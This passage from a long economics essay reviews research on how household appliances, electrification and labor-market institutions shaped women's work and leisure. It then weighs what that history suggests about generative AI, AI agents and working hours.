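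More refrigerators led to more women in the labor force only in the South. Cardia suggests that families elsewhere could manage with iceboxes, canned food and daily milk deliveries. Outside the South, better plumbing was associated with more women in the labor force, which makes sense because carrying water is heavy work with few substitutes. But the plumbing result may partly reflect the jobs available in dense towns, which also had more shops and offices that hired women.

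The 1960s better fit the idea that appliances helped move married women into paid jobs. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership*, the share of married women with jobs rose from 33 to 43 percent between 1960 and 1970, while the share of households with washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11 to 28 percent. In *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer used individual census records from both years to predict whether a married woman owned an appliance from the share of single women in her state who owned one. Single women's ownership reflects local prices and supply but does not depend on whether a particular wife has a job.

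A 2008 working paper by Lugauer, León and Coen-Pirani attributed about a third of the rise in married women's labor force participation to appliances. A data catalog's summary of the published article, *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (2010), gives the share as about 40 percent, but the article's abstract says only that appliances contributed. Participation rose by 10 points, so appliances would account for 3 to 4 of them. Since ownership rose by 17 points, these estimates imply that about one wife took a job for every four or five households that acquired the machines.

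Single women's participation did not rise in the 1960s, which is evidence against a general boom in jobs for women but doesn't rule out one for wives in particular. If employers in richer states were quicker to hire married women or to offer part-time work, and appliances also spread faster there, the estimated effect of appliances would include jobs that employers had created.

The timing supports an effect of appliances, though, because housewives' hours of housework fell sharply only after 1965. A study of the 1960s would therefore be more likely than one of the 1940s to find women moving into jobs.

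Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008) compared countries instead of American states. Cardia reports that they used appliance prices from 1975 to 1999 in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and found that women's participation in paid work rose when appliances became relatively cheaper. Such a comparison can't easily separate the effect of cheaper appliances from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as the growth of service jobs and freer trade.

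### Power lines in rural South Africa

New power lines allow a stronger test if the order in which villages were connected had little to do with women's work. South Africa connected about 2 million households to the grid between the early 1990s and 2001, almost a quarter of all its households. Dinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, studied rural KwaZulu-Natal, where almost 80 percent of households cooked with wood in the mid-1990s. South Africans who gathered firewood, mostly women, spent about two working days a week on it.

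The state power company, Eskom, paid for the connections and had to meet annual targets, so it favored places that were cheap to connect. Because power lines cost less to build on flat land, Dinkelman compared flatter communities with steeper ones between the censuses of 1996 and 2001, adjusting for distance from the grid and settlement density. She found that electrification raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points within five years. The estimated effect on men's employment was smaller and not statistically significant.

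A second method, based on household surveys, suggests that women also worked longer hours. Dinkelman reports that women in districts with an average increase in electrification worked 8.9 more hours a week, and calls this a 3.5 percent increase. Both figures cannot be right for an average district, because 3.5 percent of a 40-hour week is 1.4 hours. They would roughly agree if 8.9 hours were the effect of electrifying every household. Connections rose by about 15 percentage points in the average district, and 15 percent of 8.9 hours is 1.3 hours.

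Women's wages appear to have fallen as electricity spread, although the estimate is imprecise. If new businesses had been competing to hire women, wages should have risen, so the fall suggests more women were looking for paid work. But Dinkelman doesn't think saved housework time was the whole explanation, since the effects on men and women were not statistically different. A basic connection could power only a few things at once, such as two lights, a small refrigerator and a kettle, but that was enough to run a home business charging other people's phones or preparing food for sale. Her data did not cover such businesses.

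The comparison of flat and steep land is valid only if slope affects women's jobs only through electricity. Bensch, Gotz and Ankel-Peters (2020) later repeated the analysis in *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, and their checks cast doubt on that condition. Flat land is also easier to build roads on and to cross on the way to work, for example, so women there might have found jobs without power lines. The 9.5-point estimate is therefore uncertain.

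Results from other countries are mixed. *Access to Electricity and Gendered Labor Allocation*, a study of Ethiopia, cites research that found electricity raised women's employment but not men's in Nicaragua, and that women in Guatemala spent more time earning money. It also notes cases where households gave priority to the husband's working time. *Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018) found that in India and South Africa, electricity raised the annual incomes of men and women who already had paid work.

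### Cheaper appliances in Peru

Peru opened its economy to imports in the early 1990s, and the price of imported refrigerators and washing machines fell by about 70 percent relative to average income between 1994 and 2017. In *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera (2026) used this fall to test whether appliances led women to take paid jobs. Peru made few appliances, so the fall in prices came mostly from abroad and not from anything Peruvian women were doing.

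The share of women aged 25 to 65 in the labor force rose from 33 percent in 1993 to 56 percent in 2017. It rose faster in regions where more homes could use the new machines because they already had electricity or running water. This regional difference was larger for married women, and for women aged 30 to 45 than for those near retirement. In a 2010 survey, women in homes with a refrigerator or washing machine spent 5.9 hours a day on chores, and women with neither spent 6.8, a difference of about six hours a week. The survey compared different women, so the machines may not have caused the difference.

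Regions with good utilities probably also had more jobs, so Medina and colleagues based their main estimate on a model instead of the regional comparison. The model shares some elements with the American one, including an upfront cost for appliances, and is set to match Peru before the price fall. In the model, a 70 percent fall in appliance prices raises ownership by about 8 points and women's participation by 2.2 points, slightly less than a tenth of the actual 23-point increase in participation.

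In the model, about one woman entered the labor force for every three or four households that acquired appliances, close to the American ratio for the 1960s. The share in Peru therefore seems to be smaller mainly because fewer households bought machines in response to falling prices. Ownership of both washing machines and refrigerators actually rose by 22 points, so in the model most of that growth had other causes, such as rising incomes and new power lines. If those appliances also freed women for jobs, the total effect of appliances would be larger than a tenth, but the part caused by cheap imports would not.

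### The baby boom

If appliances reduce the work of raising each child, a mother could have another child instead of taking a job. Greenwood and other co-authors used this argument to explain the American baby boom. Between 1940 and 1960, the average number of children per woman rose by about 1.3.

Bailey and Collins (2011) tested this argument on the Amish, a religious community whose members traditionally do not use electrical appliances. Vidart (2024) recounts in *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility* that the Amish had a baby boom too. Something other than appliances must therefore have raised births among them, and it may have done the same in the rest of the country. Appliances may still have had an effect outside Amish communities, but they aren't needed to explain the baby boom.

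Vidart thinks electricity affected births in two opposite ways. Appliances reduced the time needed to raise children, while better-paid jobs increased the pay women gave up by staying home. In her model of the years from 1900 to 1940, the two effects nearly cancel, and electricity lowers births by only 0.047 children per woman, 3.1 percent of the actual fall. Without the rise in women's pay, electricity slightly raises births in the model. Women's pay therefore partly determines whether they spend the time appliances save on children or on paid work.

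### Which women employers would hire

Many American employers refused to hire married women. Cardia cites a 1931 survey of cities in which 77 percent did not hire married women as teachers and 63 percent dismissed teachers who married. In the cities that did not hire them, a married woman could not have taken a teaching job, however much time a washing machine saved her.

*The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change* (2013), by Joshua Lewis, compared American counties between 1930 and 1960, using the construction of more than 1,000 power plants to predict which places got cheaper electricity. Household electrification had no immediate effect on women's employment. But teenage daughters were more likely to attend school, and women who had grown up in modern homes were more likely to work as adults. Lewis concludes that modern household equipment could account for a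 large part of the rise in women's employment after 1950. If he is right, appliances did lead more women to take jobs, but about a generation later and less directly than Greenwood and colleagues described.

Electricity also created jobs. Vidart, in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, argues that it raised demand for skilled women, and estimates that this explains a quarter of the rise in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1940. Her explanation doesn't require a large fall in housework, and her model reproduces the slow decline in women's hours of work at home, so it fits the early decades better than a model in which housework falls by forty hours a week. For the later period, Ngai and colleagues attribute a quarter of the rise in women's paid hours from 1950 to 2019 to the growth of services and to families buying what they used to make at home. Both estimates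 come from models and cover different years, so they can't be added to the share that other researchers attribute to appliances.

The clearest evidence that the available jobs determine what happens to saved time comes from the sewing machine, which both families and clothing factories used in nineteenth-century Massachusetts. In *Liberation Technology?*, Ager and Coluccia (2026) used business directories to find the year when the first sewing-machine shop opened in each town, and followed about 100,000 women through the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. Girls from poorer families who were aged 5 to 15 when a shop opened were more likely to work for pay later, and they had fewer children. Girls from wealthier families were less likely to work for pay, and more likely to marry and have children. Towns with such shops also had more and larger women's clubs, especially where more of the women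 were well off.

The shops sold the same machine to both groups. Poorer girls could take jobs in the clothing and textile industries, which were hiring more women to run sewing machines. Factory work carried a stigma for wealthier girls, and few offices yet offered them a respectable alternative. Women used the time they saved at home for paid work when employers would hire them for jobs, and at wages, that they and their families would accept.

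## Who keeps the freed time: workers, employers or families

In nineteenth-century Massachusetts, a woman who sewed at home decided how to use the time her sewing machine saved, but a woman who used one in a clothing factory had to stay until the owner let her leave. If the factory worker learned to sew twice as fast, she might earn more, leave earlier, or make twice as many shirts for the same pay, depending on her contract.

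Housewives weren't entirely free either, since husbands and neighbors expected hot dinners and clean collars. But a housewife could sit down when the work was done and judge whether a second clean sheet was worth the trouble. An employee who finishes early usually has to stay until the end of the day. If her employer notices, she gets more work. If not, she can rest, but she gets no extra time with her family.

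### Income and substitution effects

A tool that raises hourly pay has two opposing effects on working hours. The income effect is that workers are richer and can afford more time off. The substitution effect is that each hour off costs them more in lost wages, which gives them a reason to work longer.

Suppose Ann has 100 hours a week to divide between paid work and everything else. She earns $20 an hour and chooses to work 40 hours, for $800. A new tool then doubles her pay to $40 an hour. To separate the effect of higher hourly pay from the effect of being richer, imagine that she also has to pay a flat tax of $800 a week. At 40 hours she would still take home $800, so she is no richer. But each extra hour now earns her $40 instead of $20, so she works 52 hours. Without the tax, she is $800 a week richer, spends part of that on time off, and goes back to 40 hours.

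| Hours of paid work a week | $20 an hour | $40 an hour with an $800 tax | $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| Beth | 40 | 46 | 32 |

The two workers differ only in their tastes. Ann always spends 40 percent of what she could earn in 100 hours on goods, so her income and substitution effects cancel. Beth finds more goods a poor substitute for free time (an elasticity of 0.5), so her income effect is stronger. She works 32 hours a week and earns $1,280.

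Both women get the whole gain and choose their own hours, but a salaried employee may do neither. If a tool doubles her output while her pay and hours stay the same, she is no richer and an extra hour earns her no more than before, so neither effect applies. Her employer gets the extra output, unless she slows down and keeps some of the time for herself.

### Keynes's 15-hour week

In 1930 Keynes predicted that productivity would grow four- to eightfold within a hundred years and that people would work about 15 hours a week. He assumed the income effect would far outweigh the substitution effect. Even Beth would work 22 hours if her pay rose 5.6-fold.

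American productivity grew 5.6-fold between 1930 and 2005, according to Ramey and Francis (2009), so that part of the forecast came true 25 years early. Leisure per person grew by only 3 percent. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, puts the average American working week at 38 hours in 1950 and 34 today.

Part of the explanation is that paid work moved from men to women. Men aged 25 to 54, including those without jobs, averaged 49.4 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and 36.8 in 2005, while the average for women of the same age rose from 7.9 hours to 26.1. The average for both sexes together rose slightly, from 29.6 to 31.3. The fall in men's hours is not enough to show that the income effect was stronger, because their households were also earning more from their wives' jobs.

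Paid work also fell more among the young and the old than among people in between. Between 1900 and 2005, Americans aged 14 to 17 cut their paid work by almost 18 hours a week and added about as much schoolwork. Those aged 65 and over cut theirs from 19 hours a week to 4 and gained about 14 hours of leisure.

Ramey and Francis suggest that work may also have become less unpleasant, since an office worker today probably enjoys the job more than a factory worker did in 1900. If so, people may have wanted more time off as they grew richer but minded working less, and the two changes could have offset each other. Nobody has comparable ratings of jobs from 1900, so this is hard to test. People's wants may also have grown with their incomes, as standards of housework did.

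In all these explanations, workers choose the length of their own working week. Perhaps many people wanted to work 32 hours, like Beth, but no employer offered that schedule.

### A century of American leisure

Ramey and Francis estimated weekly leisure by starting with 168 hours and subtracting 77 for sleeping, eating and washing, along with the time spent on paid work, school, home production and commuting. They assumed that commuting took a tenth as long as work and school.

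| Weekly hours of leisure | 1900 | 1930 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 14–17 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Ages 18–24 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| Ages 25–54 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| Ages 55–64 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Ages 65 and over | 47.9 | 51.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Everyone 14 and over | 36.9 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

People in their prime working years gained almost five hours of leisure by 1980 and had lost them all by 2005. The average for everyone rose by 3.7 hours over the century, though the true gain might be anything from about two hours to about seven. When Ramey and Francis replaced their least certain assumptions with extreme ones, their estimate of leisure in the early decades fell by three hours, which makes the gain larger. Other assumptions could have raised that estimate by at least two hours, which would make the gain smaller.

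Longer lives added far more leisure than shorter workweeks did. An American born in 1890 who reached 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure over the rest of his life, compared with about 143,000 for one born in 2000. Leisure's share of the remaining hours of life rose only from 24 to 26 percent.

### Why estimates since 1965 differ

*Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) found a much larger gain over a shorter period. The paper linked five national diary surveys and held the mix of ages, education and family types constant. Between 1965 and 2003, men gained 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week, mostly by doing less paid work, and women gained 4 to 8 hours, mostly by doing less housework. The ranges come from four definitions of leisure. The narrowest covers entertainment, socializing and relaxation, and the broadest covers nearly all time outside paid work and housework.

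Ramey went through their categories in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (2007) and found that some had changed between surveys.

| Weekly leisure gained, 1965–2003 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Aguiar and Hurst | 6–9 hours | 4–8 hours |
| Ramey's corrections | 1–4 hours | 3–5 hours |

The largest error concerned meals. Aguiar and Hurst counted lunch and coffee breaks at work as paid work in the early surveys, but the 2003 survey recorded most of them as eating and drinking, so a worker whose lunch hour hadn't changed would seem to be working less. Excluding meals and breaks from every survey reduces the measured fall in paid work from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2.

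Gardening caused a similar problem. The surveys up to 1993 counted yard work and pool cleaning as home maintenance, but the 2003 survey grouped them with gardening, which Aguiar and Hurst counted as leisure. Recorded time spent on "gardening and pets" then rose by more than an hour a week, although people were probably doing much the same chores.

These are errors of consistency, and Ramey's corrections are convincing. Her other changes depend on what leisure means. She moved basic child care and the care of other adults out of leisure because families can pay someone to do both, and because people in a 1985 survey enjoyed both less than their jobs. They rated paid work 7 out of 10 and basic child care 6.4. By that standard, playing with children, which they rated 8.8, is clearly leisure.

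The gains in leisure also depend on the starting date. Crooked Timber (2007), a blog, reproduced Aguiar and Hurst's figures and pointed out that most of the increase came between 1965 and 1975, the decade when housework fell fastest. Most measures of leisure changed little after 1985. On the two that leave out child care, women's leisure peaked in 1985 or 1993 and then declined.

Less-educated adults gained the most leisure, according to Aguiar and Hurst, and Ramey's corrections did not change this finding. In an earlier draft, *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2006), Aguiar and Hurst reported that people of all education levels had roughly equal leisure in 1965. Keynes would have expected educated workers to gain more, because their pay grew faster and should have bought them more free time. Either the substitution effect was stronger for them or their jobs required long hours. Some of the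 extra leisure among less-educated men may also have been unwanted time without work.

### Time that went to children

Some of the time that adults saved on housework went to their children. Between 1965 and 2003, American adults came to spend almost an hour a week more on basic child care and almost another hour on playing, reading and similar activities with children. In Ramey's figures, both fell to a low in 1993 and then rose steeply by 2003.

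The jump is probably exaggerated. Most researchers who use the 1993 survey think it missed a good deal of child care. The people who compiled the diary archive also warned that the 2003 survey recorded more child care than earlier ones for reasons they did not yet understand, although they suspected that political and global events had made parents watch their children more closely. A separate 1998 survey fits a steadier rise, as do the British diaries, in which parents' child care time doubled between 1961 and 1995.

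Whether parents gained leisure depends on which kind of child care grew, because Ramey and Francis count reading aloud as leisure in their series but bathing and dressing a toddler as work. Either way, the extra time goes to the family, though the parent may not feel any freer.

### Lighter work in the same hours

Counting hours misses a large part of what appliances did for housewives. With her electric laundry equipment, Mrs Verett walked about a tenth as far for each load. If she had then washed enough extra clothes to bring her laundry back to 8.5 hours, a time diary would have recorded no change, even though she no longer spent those hours hauling and rubbing. Ramey and Francis write that most commentators agree appliances made housework much less physical, and that their own estimates can't measure this.

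Enjoyment ratings don't measure it either. Laundry ranked near the bottom in the 1920s and again in 1985, when it scored 4.8 out of 10. A ranking compares laundry with other chores in the same year, so it would stay the same if every chore became lighter. The scores from 0 to 10 also depend on what people are used to, so a woman who had never used a scrubboard might give loading a machine a low score.

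The speed at which families bought washing machines is better evidence. Half of American homes had access to one by 1941, although housewives' total hours had hardly changed. Families must have wanted something other than shorter hours, such as cleaner clothes, lighter work or not having to pay a laundress.

Lighter housework may also have kept hours up, since in Mokyr's model women do more housework when it becomes less unpleasant. Similarly, a chatbot that writes a dull report could make someone's working day more pleasant without shortening it.

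### Longer days in occupations exposed to AI

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey to test whether AI has shortened the working day. The sample was one diary day from each of about 124,000 people aged 16 to 65, recorded between 2004 and 2023. It left out the technology industry to focus on workers who use AI rather than invent it.

The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues measured how exposed each occupation was:

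1. They took the most heavily cited 1 percent of American AI patents granted each year since 2000, about 9,000 in all.
2. A language model scored how closely each patent matched the tasks of each of about 950 occupations, on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. They added up each occupation's scores over five years and ranked the occupations.

Computer managers and management analysts ranked near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom. The table compares an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking with one a quarter of the way up. The ChatGPT and monitoring rows use separate measures of exposure to those tools.

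| Comparison | Extra paid work a week |
|---|---|
| Between occupations, 2004–2023 | 2.25 hours |
| Within an occupation, as its exposure changed | 1.15 hours |
| After ChatGPT, 2023 against 2022 | 3.75 hours |
| After 2020, jobs that people could do from home, by exposure to AI monitoring | 2.2 hours |

Leisure fell by 1.55 hours a week in the long comparison and by 3.85 hours a week after ChatGPT's release. In the long comparison, people kept up the time they spent on television and video games but spent less time socializing, relaxing and traveling.

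Jiang and colleagues give three reasons for the longer hours. One is that AI makes some workers more productive, which raises their hourly pay and gives them a reason to work more, as in Ann's case. Another is that AI helps employers see how much work people are doing. Exposure to monitoring tools made no difference to the hours of self-employed people, who have no employer watching them.

Their third reason is bargaining power. Where firms had many vacancies and had to compete for staff, the increase in hours was 2.9 hours smaller, enough to cancel the average increase of 2.8 hours. The increase was also smaller in some industries where firms faced less competition for customers. Firms whose workers put in an extra hour a week because of AI exposure earned a return on assets about a quarter of a percentage point higher. If these estimates are right, employers kept much of the gain where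 workers had few other job options.

However, exposure to AI is not the same as using it. Management analysts differ from barbers in many ways, and their hours might have lengthened without AI. The estimate halves when Jiang and colleagues compare each occupation with itself over time, which suggests that differences between occupations explain much of the larger figure.

The ChatGPT result is too large to be an effect of using ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 33 percent of organizations had adopted generative AI in 2023. Even if a third of the workers in exposed jobs used it and nobody in the other jobs did, each user would have had to work 11 hours more a week to produce a gap of 3.75 hours. The comparison also covers only one year before and one year after, and because it measures the gap between groups, the result may reflect workers in less exposed jobs cutting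 their hours in 2023. In Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used chatbots, users' hours differed from non-users' by less than 2 percent, or about three-quarters of an hour a week.

### Time saved in Korean offices

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, report a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how much AI had changed the time each task took. They also rated their output relative to its level before they used AI, which was set at 100.

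Just over half of workers had used generative AI for their jobs, and 37 percent had done so in the previous week. Those recent users reported working 3.8 percent less, or about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half the users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20 percent. The largest savings were in data analysis and problem-solving (11.8 percent). A few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer with AI.

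Users who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job, meaning breaks and idle time. They suggest that salaried workers with fixed amounts to produce have little reason to do more.

Their figures support only part of that conclusion. Among users, leisure as a share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, which is roughly a third of the 1.5 hours saved. Workers may have gone home earlier, spent the remaining hour on tasks the survey didn't ask about, or overestimated the time they saved.

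The zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. People had to guess how much they would have produced without AI, and random errors in either answer push a correlation toward zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, many of them because they were not yet used to the tools. Some of those answers may be accurate, but they make the output figures look imprecise.

Users who saved more time were more satisfied with their work even when they produced no more. The difference was small. A typical time saving of 3.8 percent went with a rise of 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5. AI could also make work better by taking over the dull parts, as appliances did with scrubbing. Suh and Oh asked which tasks people found fulfilling and report that the share of time spent on those tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

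The Korean and American results conflict less than they seem to. An American who finishes her work by three o'clock and reads the news at her desk until five may well tell an interviewer that she worked until five. Suh and Oh asked for hours excluding breaks and idle time, so they would count those two hours as time saved. In both countries, people could be spending as long at work as before, or longer, while AI made some of that time easier. The Danish records contain paid hours, so they would not show longer breaks either.

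These breaks may not last. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*, a Bank of Korea note from June 2026 recommends redesigning work and tying pay to performance so that workers use the time they save to produce more. If employers followed that advice, they would gain much of the time that workers now keep.

### Shorter weeks in 2026

Few employers have turned AI's savings into a shorter week. In *AI has cut daily working time*, Ingham (2026) reports that 43 percent of British directors say AI has shortened the working day. The figure comes from a study by monday.com, which sells work-management software, and reflects directors' opinions rather than measured hours. In the same study, 87 percent of directors said they considered employees' skill at prompting AI when appraising them, which suggests that they expect more from employees who use it.

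Other reports suggest the opposite. *The 4-day workweek died at some point in the 2020s* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes work spreading over six days, with busy Sundays. It relies on an executive at Owl Labs, a company with a business interest in remote work, so it is no better evidence about the average worker.

Schawbel has spent seven years studying the four-day week and thinks American companies will use the time AI saves to add work. His firm's research with the software company GoTo found that employees were saving more than two hours a day, about seven times what Korean users reported. If that were typical, many firms could already close on Fridays without losing output.

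In one trial of a four-day week described by Schawbel, 33 businesses gave more than 900 workers full pay for 80 percent of their hours over six months. Burnout fell, 97 percent of workers wanted to continue, and no company planned to stop. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) links the benefits in another large trial mostly to better sleep and workers feeling more able to do their jobs. These four-day-week experiments were not tests of AI.

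Workers clearly like the extra day off, but the trials are much weaker evidence that output holds up. Companies are most likely to try a shorter week if they expect it to work. In Schawbel's example, revenue was 38 percent higher than a year earlier, which the day off can hardly have caused. A researcher at Etla, a Finnish economic institute, reviewed the studies in *Nelipäiväinen työviikko?* and called the evidence dismal.

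### Schor's case that institutions decide

The sociologist Juliet Schor argues that employers, rather than workers' preferences, keep American hours long. In *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an extract in Behavioral Scientist from her 2025 book *Four Days a Week*, she rejects the idea that workers can choose as much leisure as they like. Employers offer pay and hours as a package, and someone who wants a shorter week usually has to change jobs and give up benefits or promotion.

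She gives three reasons why American employers prefer long hours:

- Health insurance costs the employer the same for each person, however long that person works. A firm that needs 160 hours of work a week pays for four policies if its employees work 40 hours and five if they work 32.
- A full-time worker loses more by being fired than someone with a half-time job, so she is less likely to challenge her boss.
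- Salaried workers cost nothing extra when they stay late. In 2022, 44 percent of American employees were on salaries, and Schor once estimated that moving from hourly pay to a salary added a hundred hours or more a year.

Schor's best evidence is the comparison with Europe. In 1950, workers in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all had longer hours than Americans. European hours then kept falling, while American hours stopped falling and later rose. Schor calculates that since 1973 the United States has used less than 8 percent of its productivity growth to reduce hours, and that western Europe has used three to four times that share. Europeans and Americans had much the same machines, so technology can't explain the difference. Schor attributes Europe's shorter hours to stronger unions, holiday laws, welfare states and more equal incomes.

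Taxes are another possible cause. The economist Edward Prescott argued that Europe's higher taxes make an extra hour of work pay less, which would shorten the week through the substitution effect even if employers let people choose their hours. Aguiar and Hurst found that American leisure rose over decades when Schor's earlier book, *The Overworked American*, described people as increasingly short of time, though Ramey's corrections narrow that disagreement. Schor's argument is better at explaining why people with jobs have kept a week of about 40 hours than why women's housework fell.

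Shorter hours could also protect jobs. *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026) argues that even a huge rise in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because countries can shorten the working week and year. If AI let a company produce the same output with a fifth less labor, it could dismiss a fifth of its staff or move everyone from 40 hours to 32. Keeping everyone's weekly pay the same would leave owners with none of the saving, so layoffs or extra output are more likely unless workers or governments can insist on shorter hours.

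Schor cites an estimate by the Autonomy Institute, a British research group, that AI could let 35 million Americans, or 28 percent of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week by 2033. A 10 percent cut in hours would be possible for 128 million people, or 71 percent. These percentages can't both be shares of the same total, because the first implies a workforce of 125 million and the second 180 million. Both estimates are forecasts of what productivity would allow. Moving from five days to four cuts eight hours from the week, but Korean users of AI have so far saved about one and a half hours.

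## Which parts of the appliance record apply to AI

Appliances spread without shortening Americans' total working hours by much, and most women who would once have been servants found other jobs. Anyone who expects AI to leave hours and jobs equally intact has to accept five premises:

- AI cuts the time each task takes.
- People use the saved time to produce more.
- Somebody still has to run the tool.
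- People who lose paid work find other work.
- The change is slow enough for them to find it.

All five were roughly true of the washing machine. AI differs from it most on whether somebody has to run the tool.

### Does AI cut the time each task takes?

AI usually saves time on the tasks people use it for, but most people don't use it for most of their tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. More than 20 percent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but usage passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six. No single task had a usage rate above 70 percent.

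The saving over a whole week is therefore small. At one load a week, the electric equipment in the 1940s farm test saved Mrs Verett 6.1 hours, or about 12 percent of a 52-hour week of housework. Korean workers who used AI reported saving 3.8 percent of their week.

That gap could close without better models. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and that people were more likely to use AI for other tasks if their job included one where AI use was common. They suggest that learning the tool takes a one-off effort, after which workers can use it for new tasks with little extra effort.

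### Will people use the saved time to produce more?

Total time stays the same only if output grows as fast as time per task falls, and sometimes it grows more slowly. The time housewives spent on clothes fell by about three hours a week between 1965 and 1975, so any extra washing took up only part of the time they saved.

People usually find something else to do when a machine saves them time. According to a February 2026 post on the economics website Econlib, this is because they do what matters most to them first, and when that takes less time, they turn to things that weren't worth the time before. The post's example is women who took paid jobs once washing machines had shortened the laundry. But this also means that each further use of people's time is worth less to them, so at some point they would rather stop. Customers can also have enough of a product. Many new apps came out in 2025,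 but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

Even unlimited demand would not determine how much people work. The blogger Nottingham points out that AI can raise the total amount of work done while the human share of it falls, so employment could rise or fall. Suppose people do 100 hours of work and AI raises the total to the equivalent of 1,000 hours. People would still work 100 hours if they did a tenth of the total, but only 50 if they did a twentieth.

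### A laundry that runs itself

The human share of housework stayed high because someone had to handle every load of laundry. A hypothetical system could collect dirty clothes from the bedroom floor, wash and iron them, and put them in the right drawers without help. The farm test gives a way to compare it with earlier equipment. The ten-minute figure in the table is invented.

| Mrs Verett's laundry | Human time per load | Loads a week that would take 8.5 hours |
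|---|---|---|
| Before electricity | 8.5 hours | 1 |
| With electric equipment | 2.4 hours | 3.5 |
| With a system that somebody has to check | 10 minutes | 51 |
| With a system that runs itself | None | No number is enough |

A family with the last system could change its sheets every day. It would pay for more soap, water and electricity but spend no more time on laundry. Standards of cleanliness would probably rise further than they did in the twentieth century because each clean sheet would cost less, but the extra washing would no longer use up the time saved.

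Higher standards would not protect jobs either. As power laundries took in more washing, they hired more people to feed the machines and iron the clothes. A laundry with the self-running system would meet the same growth in demand by buying another system. Some people would have to build and repair the systems, but the extra washing would create no jobs in the laundry.

In Ramey's model, the self-running laundry corresponds to a very high elasticity of substitution. In the worked example, where the price of machines fell by three-quarters relative to wages, an elasticity of 5 would cut housework from 16.7 hours a week to eight minutes.

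A laundry machine that ran itself would end the hours a family spends on laundry, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the family's total hours of housework and care. By 1965 housewives had moved the time they saved on cooking and clothes into shopping, driving and looking after people. A family with a self-running laundry could likewise spend longer with its children. Total hours would have to fall only if unsupervised machines could also do most of the activities people turned to next.

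### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot is more like an electric washer than a self-running laundry, because somebody has to think of the question, read the answer and use it. An AI agent can take a whole task and return the finished work.

METR, a research organization, measures the length of software task that AI agents can complete about half the time, based on an estimate of how long each task takes a human expert. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length was 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, an 18-fold increase over o1 in 14 months, and stronger models have followed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made on January 14, 2026 for the whole year already felt "much too conservative" a month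 later.

Twelve hours is more than a working day, but the agent fails about half of tasks that long, and someone has to find out which ones. Suppose checking takes a programmer two hours and catches every mistake, and she then does each failed task herself from scratch.

| Who does a 12-hour task | Human hours per task | Tasks that would take the programmer 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer alone | 12 | 1 |
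| An agent that is right 50% of the time, with checking | 8 | 1.5 |
| An agent that is right 90% of the time, with checking | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| An agent that is right 99% of the time, with checking | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| An agent that is right 99% of the time, without checking | 0 | No number is enough |

As long as the programmer checks everything, even a better agent can't cut her time below two hours a task, and her employer could still fill her week by asking for five or six times as much work. The agent becomes a self-running machine only when the checking stops. Employers and customers decide when that happens, and they may stop the checking while the agent still makes mistakes, because one mistake in a hundred tasks can cost less than two hours of a programmer's time on every task.

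Some employers have already moved in that direction. At the software company whose pull requests doubled, for example, human reviewers now comment on a smaller share of them. This is compatible with Demirer and colleagues' finding that more AI output does little to replace human effort at the next stage, since reviewers can be as busy as ever while giving each change less attention.

Human checking may last longest where somebody has to answer for mistakes. Bick and colleagues found the lowest use of AI in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people. They think liability may limit its use where care or safety is at stake. But requiring a professional to approve the work protects fewer jobs than it seems to. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to write a report and two minutes to approve an AI draft, doctors can produce the same number of reports in a tenth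 of the time.

### Robots that do housework

Appliances took over the scrubbing and left housewives with the shopping, bills and planning. AI has instead started with questions, bookings and paperwork. No robot can yet reliably do all of the laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). A robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds at this year's humanoid games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt. Laundry is harder for robots than running on a track because clothes change shape, and a shirt can be inside out with one sleeve trapped under a towel.

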